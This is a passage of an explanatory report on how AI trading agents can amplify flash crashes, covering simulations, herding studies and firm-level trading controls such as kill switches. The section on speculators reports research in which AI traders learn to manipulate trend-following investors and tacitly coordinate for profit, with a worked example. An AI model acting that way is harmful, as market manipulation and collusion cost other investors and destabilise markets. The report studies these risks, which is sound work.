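Suppose 400 agents each send an order to sell 300 shares in 5% of minutes. If they decide independently, about 20 of them sell in a typical minute and almost never more than 35, so together they almost never sell more than 10,500 shares in a minute. If they all respond to the same trigger, all 400 sell in the same 5% of minutes, putting 120,000 shares on the market each time. The average is 6,000 shares a minute in both cases, and each agent's own trading record looks the same, so a tester who examines one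 agent cannot tell which case applies.

Agents' orders can coincide because they use the same language model, read the same news, or pursue the same objective, such as cutting risk after a loss. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, of which 12 use models from the GPT-4 family and 14 take news as an input.

A standard formula shows how much this overlap matters. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents' orders, N agents produce swings in total orders as large, relative to their number, as a smaller group of independent agents would:

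effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 400 agents, the effective number of independent agents is 400 if ρ is 0, about 10 if ρ is 0.1, and 2 if ρ is 0.5. Adding agents doesn't help much, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Wang and Saxena cite a measurement from a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

### How three language models trade one position

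Wang and Saxena first measured the decisions of three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, outside any market. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description gave a stock's recent prices and the agent's position of 300 shares, which was either newly bought or worth 3% less than it had cost. The price had changed by between −6% and +6% over the previous five minutes. Half the descriptions also contained an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. The model had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade if it bought or sold.

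| | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells after the headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| After a price fall without a headline | Never trades | Sells if already losing money (89% of cases after a 6% fall) | Buys with a new position (up to 67%), sells if already losing money (up to 33%) |

When the models sold after the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the position. Changing the headline, or using a prompt in which analysts and a risk manager advise the trader, made little difference. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for every combination of headline and prompt, and Luna sold in at least 20.

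Luna's answers show a gap in the feedback-gain test described earlier. The test uses only artificial price falls, so it would measure Luna's gain as zero, even though one headline makes Luna sell everything.

A test based on a well-known crash can also mislead testers, because a model may pass it by remembering the crash. The researchers showed Gemini a false news tweet from 2013 that had briefly moved the stock market. With the original wording, which named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of its decisions, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Testers should therefore change names, dates and figures.

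### The simulated market

The market in the experiment trades one asset, worth $100 throughout, for one hour. Each second, the price changes according to

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount

λ is the price impact, which starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when the price has been volatile during the past minute. Traders who know the asset's value buy when it is cheap. For every dollar that the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second.

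Each AI agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, the time a widely used multi-agent design took to decide. The agents made their decisions at staggered times. To avoid calling a language model for every decision, the researchers had the agents buy and sell with the probabilities measured in the first part of the experiment. They ran the market with 0 to 800 agents and 50 random seeds per setting, using the same seeds with and without agents.

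Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

- The false headline reaches each agent with a probability of 14/15. Without agents, the price falls by 0.1%.
- A program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Without agents, the price falls by 2.6%.
- A program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which produces a fall about as deep as in 2010. Without agents, the price falls by 9.2%.

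Wang and Saxena count it as a flash crash when the price falls at least 5% below the asset's value, and as a severe one when it falls at least 10% below.

### How a headline crashed the market

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. The rate rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. The other two models' crash rates were within eight percentage points of DeepSeek's with up to 200 agents, and all three models crashed in every run with 300 or more.

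Those 300 agents held 90,000 shares, fewer than the 120,000 that the smaller sell program sold without causing a crash. The difference is mostly a matter of speed. A steady sale lowers the price until the value traders buy shares as fast as the seller sells them, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

The table compares this estimate with the simulation, assuming that every agent that receives the headline sells within 240 seconds.

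| Source of selling | Shares per second | Estimated fall | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000-share program | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 220,000-share program | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 200 agents | 233 | 2.9% | At least 5% in 92% of runs |
| 400 agents | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The estimate works well for the two programs but is too low for the agents, probably because the programs sell evenly, while each agent sells 300 shares in one order and several orders can arrive together by chance. One such order lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by 60 cents when price impact is highest. Two variations support this explanation. With 200 agents, no runs crashed when price impact stayed constant or when each agent split its sale into four equal orders over one cycle. But with 400 agents, every run crashed in both variations.

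The price recovered within minutes in these runs because the value traders bought the cheap shares. The agents' owners still ended up worse off than investors who did nothing, by an average of 5.2% of their holdings with 400 agents and 10.5% with 800.

### How the agents changed the two large sales

The smaller sale could cause a crash even without false news. When the program's selling left DeepSeek agents with a loss, some of them sold too, which lowered the price further and caused losses for others. Flash crashes occurred in 32% of runs with 200 of these agents and in 94% with 300. Gemini agents did some buying as the price fell, so it took 600 of them to cause a crash in 58% of runs. Luna agents had no effect.

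The larger sale would have caused a 9.2% crash without the DeepSeek agents, but 400 of them deepened it to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%. Most of their orders arrived near the end of the program's sale, when the price was already close to its low.

The next table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents. The number in brackets is the amplification factor, here calculated from the averages over all seeds.

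| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% (about 100) | 9.6% (about 100) | 9.5% (about 100) |
| 120,000-share sale | 2.6% | 2.6% (1.0) | 6.7% (2.6) | 4.6% (1.8) |
| 220,000-share sale | 9.2% | 9.2% (1.0) | 17.3% (1.9) | 10.8% (1.2) |

The factors for the headline are too imprecise to be useful, because 0.1% is a rounded figure and there would have been almost no fall without the agents. The depth of the fall is more informative for the headline. For the larger sale, the factor of 1.9 means the agents caused nearly half the total fall.

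Each probability comes from only nine answers, so the researchers resampled the answers 30 times and reran the market to test how certain the results were. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the larger sale produced price falls of 15.8% to 18.1% in the middle 90% of cases. But with 800 Gemini agents, the proportion of smaller sales that led to crashes ranged from 0% to 100%, because Gemini rarely sold in response to price alone and a few answers made a large difference.

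### Which controls worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that operate outside the language model. The first, a temporary kill switch, blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price drops within 60 seconds by more than three times the standard deviation of one-minute moves in calm conditions. The second limits each position to 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

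| Controls on 400 DeepSeek agents | False headline | 120,000-share sale | 220,000-share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Price-triggered kill switch | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking a second source prevented the crash set off by the headline, but it did not help with the two sales, where agents were reacting to prices. The check also has to work for almost all agents. When it failed for half of the 400, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. The loss limit was weaker against the headline than against the sales. Agents sold on the headline before they had lost anything, so the market still crashed in 6% of those runs.

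A loss limit can either halt an agent or sell its position, and the results differed greatly. When the researchers replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first agents to reach the threshold sold their shares, which pushed others past it. If all 400 agents sell their 120,000 shares almost at once, the price falls by $48 even at the calm-market impact of $0.0004 per share, and value traders who buy 80 shares a second per dollar cannot absorb the shares in time. A halted agent adds no selling, so it cannot push the next agent over its threshold. The kill switch did not prevent the collapse because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the kill switch and stop-losses in place, the larger sale led to a collapse in all 150 runs.

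For a single investor in a deep market, a stop-loss may still be the better protection, since a halted agent keeps its shares and can lose more. Wang and Saxena tested this with an 8% fall in the asset's true value. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up four to six percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the kill switch and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. The test included only one drop, so it doesn't show how an investor whose agent was halted would fare if the value kept falling.

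The kill switch also interrupts harmless trading. In calm markets, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per hour and Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times per hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5.

Faster language models would not replace these controls. When DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, they sold sooner as the price fell, and the larger sale led to a 35.9% drop. The study's version of the exchange pause for large American stocks never started in 300 runs with the headline, because it compares the price with a five-minute average and the price drifted down over four minutes. It did start in the larger sale, where it reduced the fall with DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

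The controls have an advantage in this market that they might not have in a real one, because the value traders keep buying whatever happens. Halting the agents therefore removes sellers but few buyers. On 6 May 2010, automatic pauses inside trading firms stopped many of the market makers whose bids other traders needed. A kill switch that stops all of an agent's orders could also remove needed bids if the agent is one of the main buyers.

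### How much depends on the set-up

The market in this experiment was thin. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, which is more typical of a lightly traded stock than of a large one. The number of agents needed for a crash rose roughly in proportion to market depth. Wang and Saxena point out that the 1,500 agents needed in a market five times as deep would be only about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood.

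That comparison overstates how close the danger is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, whereas the average Robinhood agentic account holds about $1,700, based on the unconfirmed figure given earlier. The 1,500 agents would hold $45 million, or 18% of the roughly $250 million in all of those accounts, and they would all have to own the same stock. A crash of this kind seems plausible today in a small stock popular with agents' owners, but much less so in a large one.

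The agents' timing also matters. In one variation, each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds. The headline then caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. Real agents check the news at different intervals, so this result may be closer to practice than the main one.

Most agents in the experiment received the same short prompt, without the memory and internal debate of more elaborate designs. Giving them five investor personalities, such as a long-term saver or a day trader, reduced crashes with 200 DeepSeek agents from about 90% of runs to 4%, but 400 still crashed the market every time. Diversity among agents helps only if it doesn't add traders who sell when prices fall. Luna agents told to trade on momentum did so, and 400 Luna agents now turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run, compared with none before the personalities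 were added.

The other traders are even simpler. They all know that the asset is worth $100, so a recovery is guaranteed, and none of them borrows money or cancels bids out of fear. With 400 agents, halving the number of value traders increased the price drop after the larger sale from 17.3% to 31.6%, although it also doubled the drop without agents. The exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to any particular stock. The ranking of the controls is more reliable, since in all 15 variations the kill switch and loss limits together kept the drop within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents.

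As a check on the use of fixed probabilities, Luna itself made each agent's decisions in 15 further runs for ten minutes after the headline, given prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. Nine of the ten runs with 200 agents crashed, as did all five with 400 agents, the same result as with the measured probabilities.

### Investors who run from a sound fund

Agents can also act together because they have learned the same lesson from experience. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the experiment described at the start of this reference, in which Q-learning and language-model agents invest in a fund. Investors who stay in the fund can expect less when more of the others cash out early, while a stronger economy makes staying more attractive.

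Economic theory predicts that all investors cash out when conditions are bad and all stay when conditions are good. In between, either outcome is possible, because each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. When there was no risk that the fund would default, both the Q-learning investors and the language models followed the theory at the two extremes. In the middle, the Q-learning investors settled on a sharp cut-off and all acted alike, while only some of the language models cashed out.

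The researchers then added a risk of default but kept the average return the same, which should not matter to an investor who cares only about the average. The language models hardly reacted, but the hot stove effect led the Q-learning investors to cash out even in strong conditions.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose cashing out always pays 1. Staying pays 2 with a 70% chance and nothing otherwise, which is 1.4 on average, so staying is the better choice. The program keeps a score for staying and moves it halfway towards each new result:

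new score = old score + 0.5 × (result − old score)

If the score starts at the correct value of 1.4, one default reduces it to 0.7. That is below 1, so the program cashes out, receives 1 every time, and gets no more information about staying. A long run of good results doesn't prevent this, because the score stays below 2 and the next default halves it to less than 1. The program would recover if it sometimes stayed in the fund as an experiment, but Anand and colleagues find that their investors experimented too little to correct the mistake.

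In a fund, the mistake spreads because a default hits every investor who stayed, and staying becomes less rewarding once others start to cash out. Anand and colleagues contrast this coordination, which leaves every investor worse off, with collusion, in which programs coordinate on something that benefits them all.

The language models avoided these runs, but identical copies disagreed in middling conditions because the prompt gave them no reason to expect one action from the others rather than another. When each copy received a slightly different private estimate of economic conditions, their behaviour became more consistent, and they cashed out below a similar cut-off, as theory predicts. Since different information made the agents act more alike, it is not safe to assume that varied inputs will always lead to varied orders.

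This experiment is about decisions to leave a fund, so it has no order book and can't show how quickly a price would fall. Its main lesson for a trading firm is that reinforcement-learning agents with the same history of losses may all have learned to leave at the same time.

### Speculators who exploit trend-followers

Some agents might deepen a fall because it makes them money. In research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein show that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

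A hypothetical trade shows how a speculator can profit by exploiting trend-followers. The speculator sells 1,000 shares at an average of $99.90, which lowers the price from $100.00 to $99.80. If nobody reacts, buying the shares back raises the price back to $100.00 and costs an average of $99.90 per share, so the speculator makes nothing. If trend-followers react with a feedback gain of 0.4, their selling extends the 20-cent fall to 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 33 cents. The speculator then buys back at an average of about $99.77 and makes $133, as long as the trend-followers don't start buying before it has finished. A higher gain makes the profit larger.

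Rivals could spoil this trade by buying as soon as the price dipped, so it works better if speculators hold back together. Programs may be able to learn to do this without any agreement. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports that reinforcement-learning traders in earlier simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have under competition.

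Simulations can show that this strategy is possible, but not that anyone uses it. Tests of a trend-following agent should include a trader who profits from triggering the agent's trades, because an agent whose feedback looks harmless against random sellers may perform much worse against a trader who has learned when it sells.

### AI wealth managers and the choice of model

If shared models make agents act alike, spreading clients across more AI companies might make their trades less similar. Kohli (2026) tested this idea in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, using a simulation of AI agents that manage savings. Each day, the agents form views on 20 stocks, choose a portfolio and run an automated risk check, and their trades move prices.

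Kohli first calculated how independent the agents' views would be. He used data showing that one company had 80.5% of chatbot use, and assumed that 40% of the variation in views came from a client's own circumstances. He also assumed a correlation of 0.48 between different companies' models, based on earlier research. The average correlation between two clients' views is then

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

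where 0.66 measures market concentration (the sum of the companies' squared market shares). By the formula given earlier, millions of clients are worth about 1 ÷ 0.49, or two, independent investors. Spreading them across a very large number of companies would raise this only to 3.5, since the models would still largely agree.

Kohli measured how much the agents themselves moved the stock index over five days, and took the worst 1% of these moves. This figure was a fall of 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Surprisingly, concentration did not make these market-wide falls worse. Moving from many independent views to a single AI company may even have reduced them slightly.

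An agent that prefers banks to oil companies sells oil shares and buys bank shares, which moves both prices but largely leaves the index unchanged. The risk check, by contrast, makes an agent sell some of everything. Half of the simulated agents reduced their holdings when volatility rose, and 30% halved them after a 15% loss. All of them used the same volatility estimate, whichever company's model they ran on.

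So changing those rules was more effective than changing models. Giving agents different thresholds, spreading their trades over several days and limiting their share of trading reduced the worst 1% figure by 63% when combined. Spreading clients across more companies increased it by 0.2%.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents added. If they had managed 10% of the market in 2020, the fall would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper than the 39.7% in his data, an amplification factor of 1.22. In the slower decline of 2008, they would have made the low slightly less deep, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before the market reached it.

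Concentration still matters when one company's model makes an error. The same burst of mistaken pessimism lowered the index by 1.05% when it affected a company with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal companies.

Kohli's main finding depends on the selling rule being separate from the model. The preprint uses formulas in place of language models and applies the same risk check to every company, so the choice of model can't change the most dangerous part of the system. In Wang and Saxena's market, the model decides whether to sell after a fall, and the choice of model matters a lot, as the contrast between Luna and DeepSeek shows. Kohli's simulation also moves in daily steps, so it is more informative about a bad week than about a five-minute crash.

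### Evidence that language models herd less than people

The best evidence on the other side comes from Hansen and Lee, who repeated a 2009 laboratory game with language models in place of the original 32 financial professionals. They used versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova that are now well out of date.

In most versions of the game, an asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds by ignoring the signal and copying the majority. Across versions, the models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models acted the same way whatever their signal was in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. In those cases, the models usually went against the crowd.

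If trading agents behave like this, they could make markets steadier. They would not join in panic selling when prices fall, and they would place different orders because they respond to different signals.

But the models' behavior was partly a mistake. In one round, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. If each trade reflected the trader's signal, a trader who then received a bad signal could count four good signals and two bad ones. The net of two good signals makes the odds of the high value (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, and the expected value about 84. Hansen and Lee give 83, because some earlier trades may have been random. Buying at 62 was clearly profitable, but the model ignored the earlier trades, valued the asset at 30 and sold.

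When the researchers explained how to use the trading history and asked for the highest profit, the models followed their own signals much less often, in only 19% of decisions. In 59%, they traded the same way whatever their signal was, mostly with the crowd. Firms that deploy trading agents will probably give them similar instructions, so the low figures for herding may not hold in practice.

The models' behavior also depended on trivial details. They followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant a good signal and red a bad one. Swapping the colors cut this to 51%, and the models then bought on bad signals and sold on good ones in a quarter of decisions.

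Liu, discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas workshop, said it is unclear what a private signal would be in a real market, because almost all the information an AI agent can get is public. He also asked whether the professionals, who were tested before 2009, are still a fair comparison.

### What separates the results

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of herding. In Hansen and Lee's game, an agent herds if it copies other traders even when its own information points the other way. Wang and Saxena's agents herd by selling on the same headline, and the market crashes because they have all read it, even though none of them copies another. An agent that never copies other traders could therefore still be among the most dangerous when many agents read the same news.

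| Experiment | What the agents have in common | What they respond to | Did they act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena, headline | The news item | News | Yes, with all three models |
| Wang and Saxena, large sales | The prompt and a losing position | Price | DeepSeek strongly, Gemini partly, Luna no |
| Anand and colleagues, Q-learning | Experience of defaults | Learned scores | Yes, even in good conditions |
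| Anand and colleagues, language models | The model and prompt | Expected choices of others | Only partly in middling conditions |
| Kohli | The volatility estimate and risk rules | Market volatility | Yes, whatever the number of AI companies |
| Hansen and Lee | The rules of the game | Private signals and past trades | Rarely, until told to maximize profit |

The agents act alike when a shared input clearly favors one action, as an accounting investigation does. If the input supports two choices equally, even identical copies can disagree. This is why a shared model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a crash. When Wang and Saxena mixed the three models, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of headline runs. The mixture reduced the fall after the larger sale from 17.3% to 12.8% because Luna does not sell in response to price.

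A theoretical paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), reaches a compatible conclusion. Its formula for the added risk has the same shape as the one for the total fall, 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r grows with the combined strength of several effects. The paper accepts that AI can improve prices and lower costs when there are few AI users, the systems vary or feedback is weak. *Machine Spirits* (2026) finds that markets of language-model traders can behave in many different ways, and that it is hard to predict whether a price bubble will form. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that such traders share many human biases, which together produce familiar market-wide patterns, and suggests correcting the biases through the prompt. A prompt can also make matters worse, as it did with Wang and Saxena's momentum traders.

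*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that a measure of extreme losses rises with herding whether or not the herding is in each agent's interest. A tester can therefore count simultaneous orders without judging whether the agents are acting rationally.

Testers have to make that count separately for each kind of stress. If bad news is rare, 400 agents that always sell together on bad news would look nearly independent in an average over calm and stressful periods. A more useful test gives several hundred copies of the agent the same headline, then the same sudden price fall without a headline, then the same loss on their positions, and records how many shares they try to sell each minute. Running those orders through a reactive simulator gives the number of agents needed for a crash. A firm that supplies an agent to the public can compare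 that number with how many of its customers own the same stock.

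## Setting limits inside the trading firm

A firm can limit the harm its trading program does by placing controls between the program and the exchange. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, such controls blocked orders regardless of the agent's reason for sending them, so the same controls can cover a hand-written rule, a learned policy or an LLM trading agent.

If a firm sets its thresholds too tight, they block orders it needs, such as a sale that would reduce its risk, but looser thresholds let harmful orders through. Many firms therefore use two levels. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls them soft and hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who can still send the order. A hard block has a higher threshold, and traders cannot override it.

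### Price and size checks

The firm first checks each order's price and size. A price collar rejects orders priced too far from the current market. For example, the fund in the invented order book wants to sell 2,000 shares. Suppose its collar forbids sales more than 1% below the best bid of $100.00. In the thin book, the fund would sell 1,500 shares and keep 500, and the price would fall by one dollar instead of two.

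A collar that moves with the price can't stop a long slide. Ten sales, each 1% below the one before, lower the price by almost 10% without breaching the collar. A second check that compares the current price with the price when the order arrived would stop these sales. But after genuine bad news, the same check could prevent a firm from selling shares it has good reason to sell.

Size checks cap an order's quantity, its value or its share of the stock's average daily volume, mainly to catch typing and programming errors. A firm can base the thresholds on its own past orders. If 99.9% of a desk's orders are below $20 million, a soft block at $20 million would interrupt one order in 1,000, and a hard block at $100 million would still allow occasional larger orders. False alarms delay clients' orders, and if they are frequent, traders learn to click through warnings without reading them.

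When an execution algorithm splits up an order, these checks must also cover the whole order. Each small piece of the mutual fund's 2010 sale could have passed a size check that the full 75,000 contracts would have failed. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit both the original "parent" order and the "child" orders made from it.

### How Citigroup sent $189 billion of orders by mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total in a field that relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

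| Stage | Orders | Value | Control that was missing, loose or overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket created | 349 | $444 billion | No hard block on a basket's total value, although the New York desk had used one since 2013 |
| After hard blocks on single orders | 291 | $196 billion | The $2 billion limit per order was too high, and this route had no hard block based on daily volume |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion | The trader overrode the soft blocks in a list of 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, then accepted a box showing the $196 billion total |
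| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion | The control on price moves since arrival was set at 15% |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion | Staff monitoring the orders did not escalate the alerts |

Citigroup had raised the price-move threshold from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. A soft block on the basket's total value did go off, but its alert showed the value as unavailable because of the missing data.

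The sales lasted just under 14 minutes and cost Citigroup $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the start. The suspensions and the execution algorithm, which was spreading the sale over the rest of the day, limited the amount sold to about 0.7% of the $189 billion.

Citigroup then gave London a hard block of $4 billion per basket, the same as New York's. That is still almost 70 times the intended sale of $58 million, so an error that turned that sale into one of $3 billion, more than twice what was sold on the day, would not be blocked. Other checks would have to catch it, including the single-order limit, which Citigroup cut to $250 million, and a new hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume.

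### Position and loss caps

An order that passes the size checks can still take the firm's total holding too high. A position cap prevents this only if it counts orders still waiting to trade. Suppose a program is allowed to hold up to 10,000 shares and already has 9,000. Five buy orders for 1,000 shares each would pass if checked separately, but together they could take the holding to 14,000.

A firm can set its position cap by dividing the loss it can afford by the price move it wants to survive. If it can lose $500,000 and plans for a 10% move, the cap is $5 million. For a 41% move, like the Swiss franc's rise, the cap is about $1.2 million. The cap should allow trades that reduce the position, since blocking them would prevent the firm from cutting the risk the cap was meant to limit.

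A loss cap stops a trading program after it has lost a set amount. The cap doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong, but some of the damage happens before it takes effect. Bad price data can also trigger the cap by making it look as if the program has lost money when it hasn't.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The American broker Knight Capital had position limits in 2012, but they did not stop its faulty router. The router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight moved this counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

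In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with this setting on, that server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals.

| Chance to prevent or limit the loss | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Moving the counter in 2005 | A new test of the old function |
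| Installing the new code | A second person to check all eight servers |
| Before the market opened | A procedure for reading 97 automatic emails that reported a Power Peg error |
| Orders leaving the router | A comparison of orders going out with those coming in; a 9.5% price limit did not apply to these orders |
| Positions building up | A link between the account's $2 million limit and the router |
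| Staff noticing the positions | Automatic alerts, and rules on when to disconnect |

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The average trade was about 100 shares, so checking the size of each one would have revealed nothing unusual. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

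If Knight's positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A hard limit of $2 million may have been too low, because the account also held positions from other sources. But at that pace, even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds. If losses were proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million instead of more than $460 million.

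### Message limits

A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a program can send in a given period. It can stop a program stuck in a loop, and it protects the exchange's computers from overload. EU rules published by Better Regulation also require exchanges to limit the orders each member sends per second, and this limit still applies if the firm's own fails.

Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second during the incident. But it normally handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares, so a limit on its total traffic would have had to be high. A limit on each customer order would have been more precise, because each order led to about 19,000 trades on average. ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, which would have detected this loop almost at once.

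Message limits may have done more than the price-move control to contain Citigroup's error. The FCA mentions 226 suspensions for excessive message rates, while the price-move control suspended eight orders.

A message limit can be dangerous for a market maker, which has to cancel many old bids when the price moves quickly. If the limit blocks the cancellations, the market maker has to buy at prices it no longer wants to pay. The limit should therefore block new orders first and leave room for cancellations.

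### Kill switches

If the earlier controls fail, a kill switch blocks a system's orders without relying on the system to stop itself. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which program and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one system without shutting down the others.

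A kill switch has to block a trading program's route to the exchange as well as cancel its orders, because a program that is still running can send new orders within milliseconds. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that many firms ran their checks on an internal server that orders had to pass through before leaving the firm.

The trigger for a kill switch should depend on how certain the fault is. A router that has bought more shares than customers ordered is clearly malfunctioning, so the switch can act without waiting for a person. A sharp price fall is weaker evidence of a fault, and stopping every program could interrupt useful trades. For example, an arbitrageur that has bought the E-mini but not yet sold the matching shares would be left with a risk it did not intend to take.

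### Who acts on an alert

Staff need to know in advance who can disconnect a system and when. Knight's technology team left the router trading while they looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight eventually lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran, so disconnecting it first would almost certainly have cost less, even with customers waiting.

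At Citigroup, the desk that normally watched these orders had handed its duties to another desk because of scheduled leave. Staff on the second desk called colleagues and checked news services to find out why the market was falling, but they did not escalate the alerts. Another monitoring team received only eight of the alerts because its system had filtered out the rest. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the orders.

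ESMA suggests that a soft block should require the trader to take an active step, such as re-entering the order details. Retyping the same field might not have helped at Citigroup, because the trader would probably have typed 58 million again. The system would have revealed the error if it had required the trader to enter the intended total in dollars and compared that with its own figure, provided the price data were available.

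Automatic limits also have to contain the damage until somebody responds:

largest unwanted trading = maximum value traded per second × response time in seconds

If a person needs five minutes to respond and the firm can tolerate $10 million of unwanted trades, the program must not trade more than about $33,000 a second. Five minutes is a realistic assumption, since Citigroup's trader noticed a problem at 09:07 and took until 09:10:30 to cancel the orders.

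### Halting or selling out

Once a control has stopped a program, the firm must decide what to do with the position. Automatic selling can make a crash worse, as the stop-losses in Wang and Saxena's simulation did. Keeping the position avoids this but leaves the firm exposed if the price keeps falling.

Suppose a firm holds 20,000 shares in a thin market where each 1,000 sold lowers the price by 50 cents. Selling everything at once pushes the price down by $10, so the firm receives an average of $5 less per share and loses $100,000. If it stops trading and keeps the shares, it loses nothing if the price holds and $300,000 if the price falls by $15. Stopping loses less on average if the chance of that fall is below one in three.

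This comparison ignores the harm to other traders, which favors halting, and the risk of bankruptcy, which can favor selling. A firm with only $200,000 of capital could survive the sale but not the further fall. A middle course is to halt first, then sell slowly with a price limit as buyers return. A firm trading with borrowed money may not have this choice, because its lender or exchange can sell its position. Such a firm needs a smaller position cap from the start.

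### When every firm's controls work

Knight and Citigroup each sent orders by mistake, and better internal controls could have stopped them. On 6 May 2010, the market crashed even though hardly any system malfunctioned. Controls that protect each firm from its own mistakes and losses don't prevent many firms from selling or withdrawing from the market at the same time.

Market makers face this problem most directly. Suppose ten of them supply equal shares of the depth, sellers have a combined feedback gain of 0.5, and price impact is inversely proportional to depth. A $1 shock then leads to a $2 fall. If one market maker leaves, the gain rises to 0.56 and the fall to $2.25, so each firm can truthfully say that its own departure made little difference. If five leave, the gain reaches 1, and each fall triggers enough selling to cause another of the same size.

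A firm that keeps buying as prices fall can face ruinous losses, so a rule that forbids withdrawal could cause bankruptcies or discourage firms from making markets at all. A firm can instead withdraw in steps, lowering its bids and reducing their size but keeping a small bid in the book until its losses reach a set limit. This still reduces liquidity, but more gradually than a shutdown. The firm can also plan how to return, starting with small orders.

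RTS 6 contains the same tension. It requires testing methods to ensure that a trading program "continues to work effectively in stressed market conditions" and can be switched off if necessary, but it does not specify when protecting the firm should take priority over keeping bids in the market.

### What the rules require in 2026

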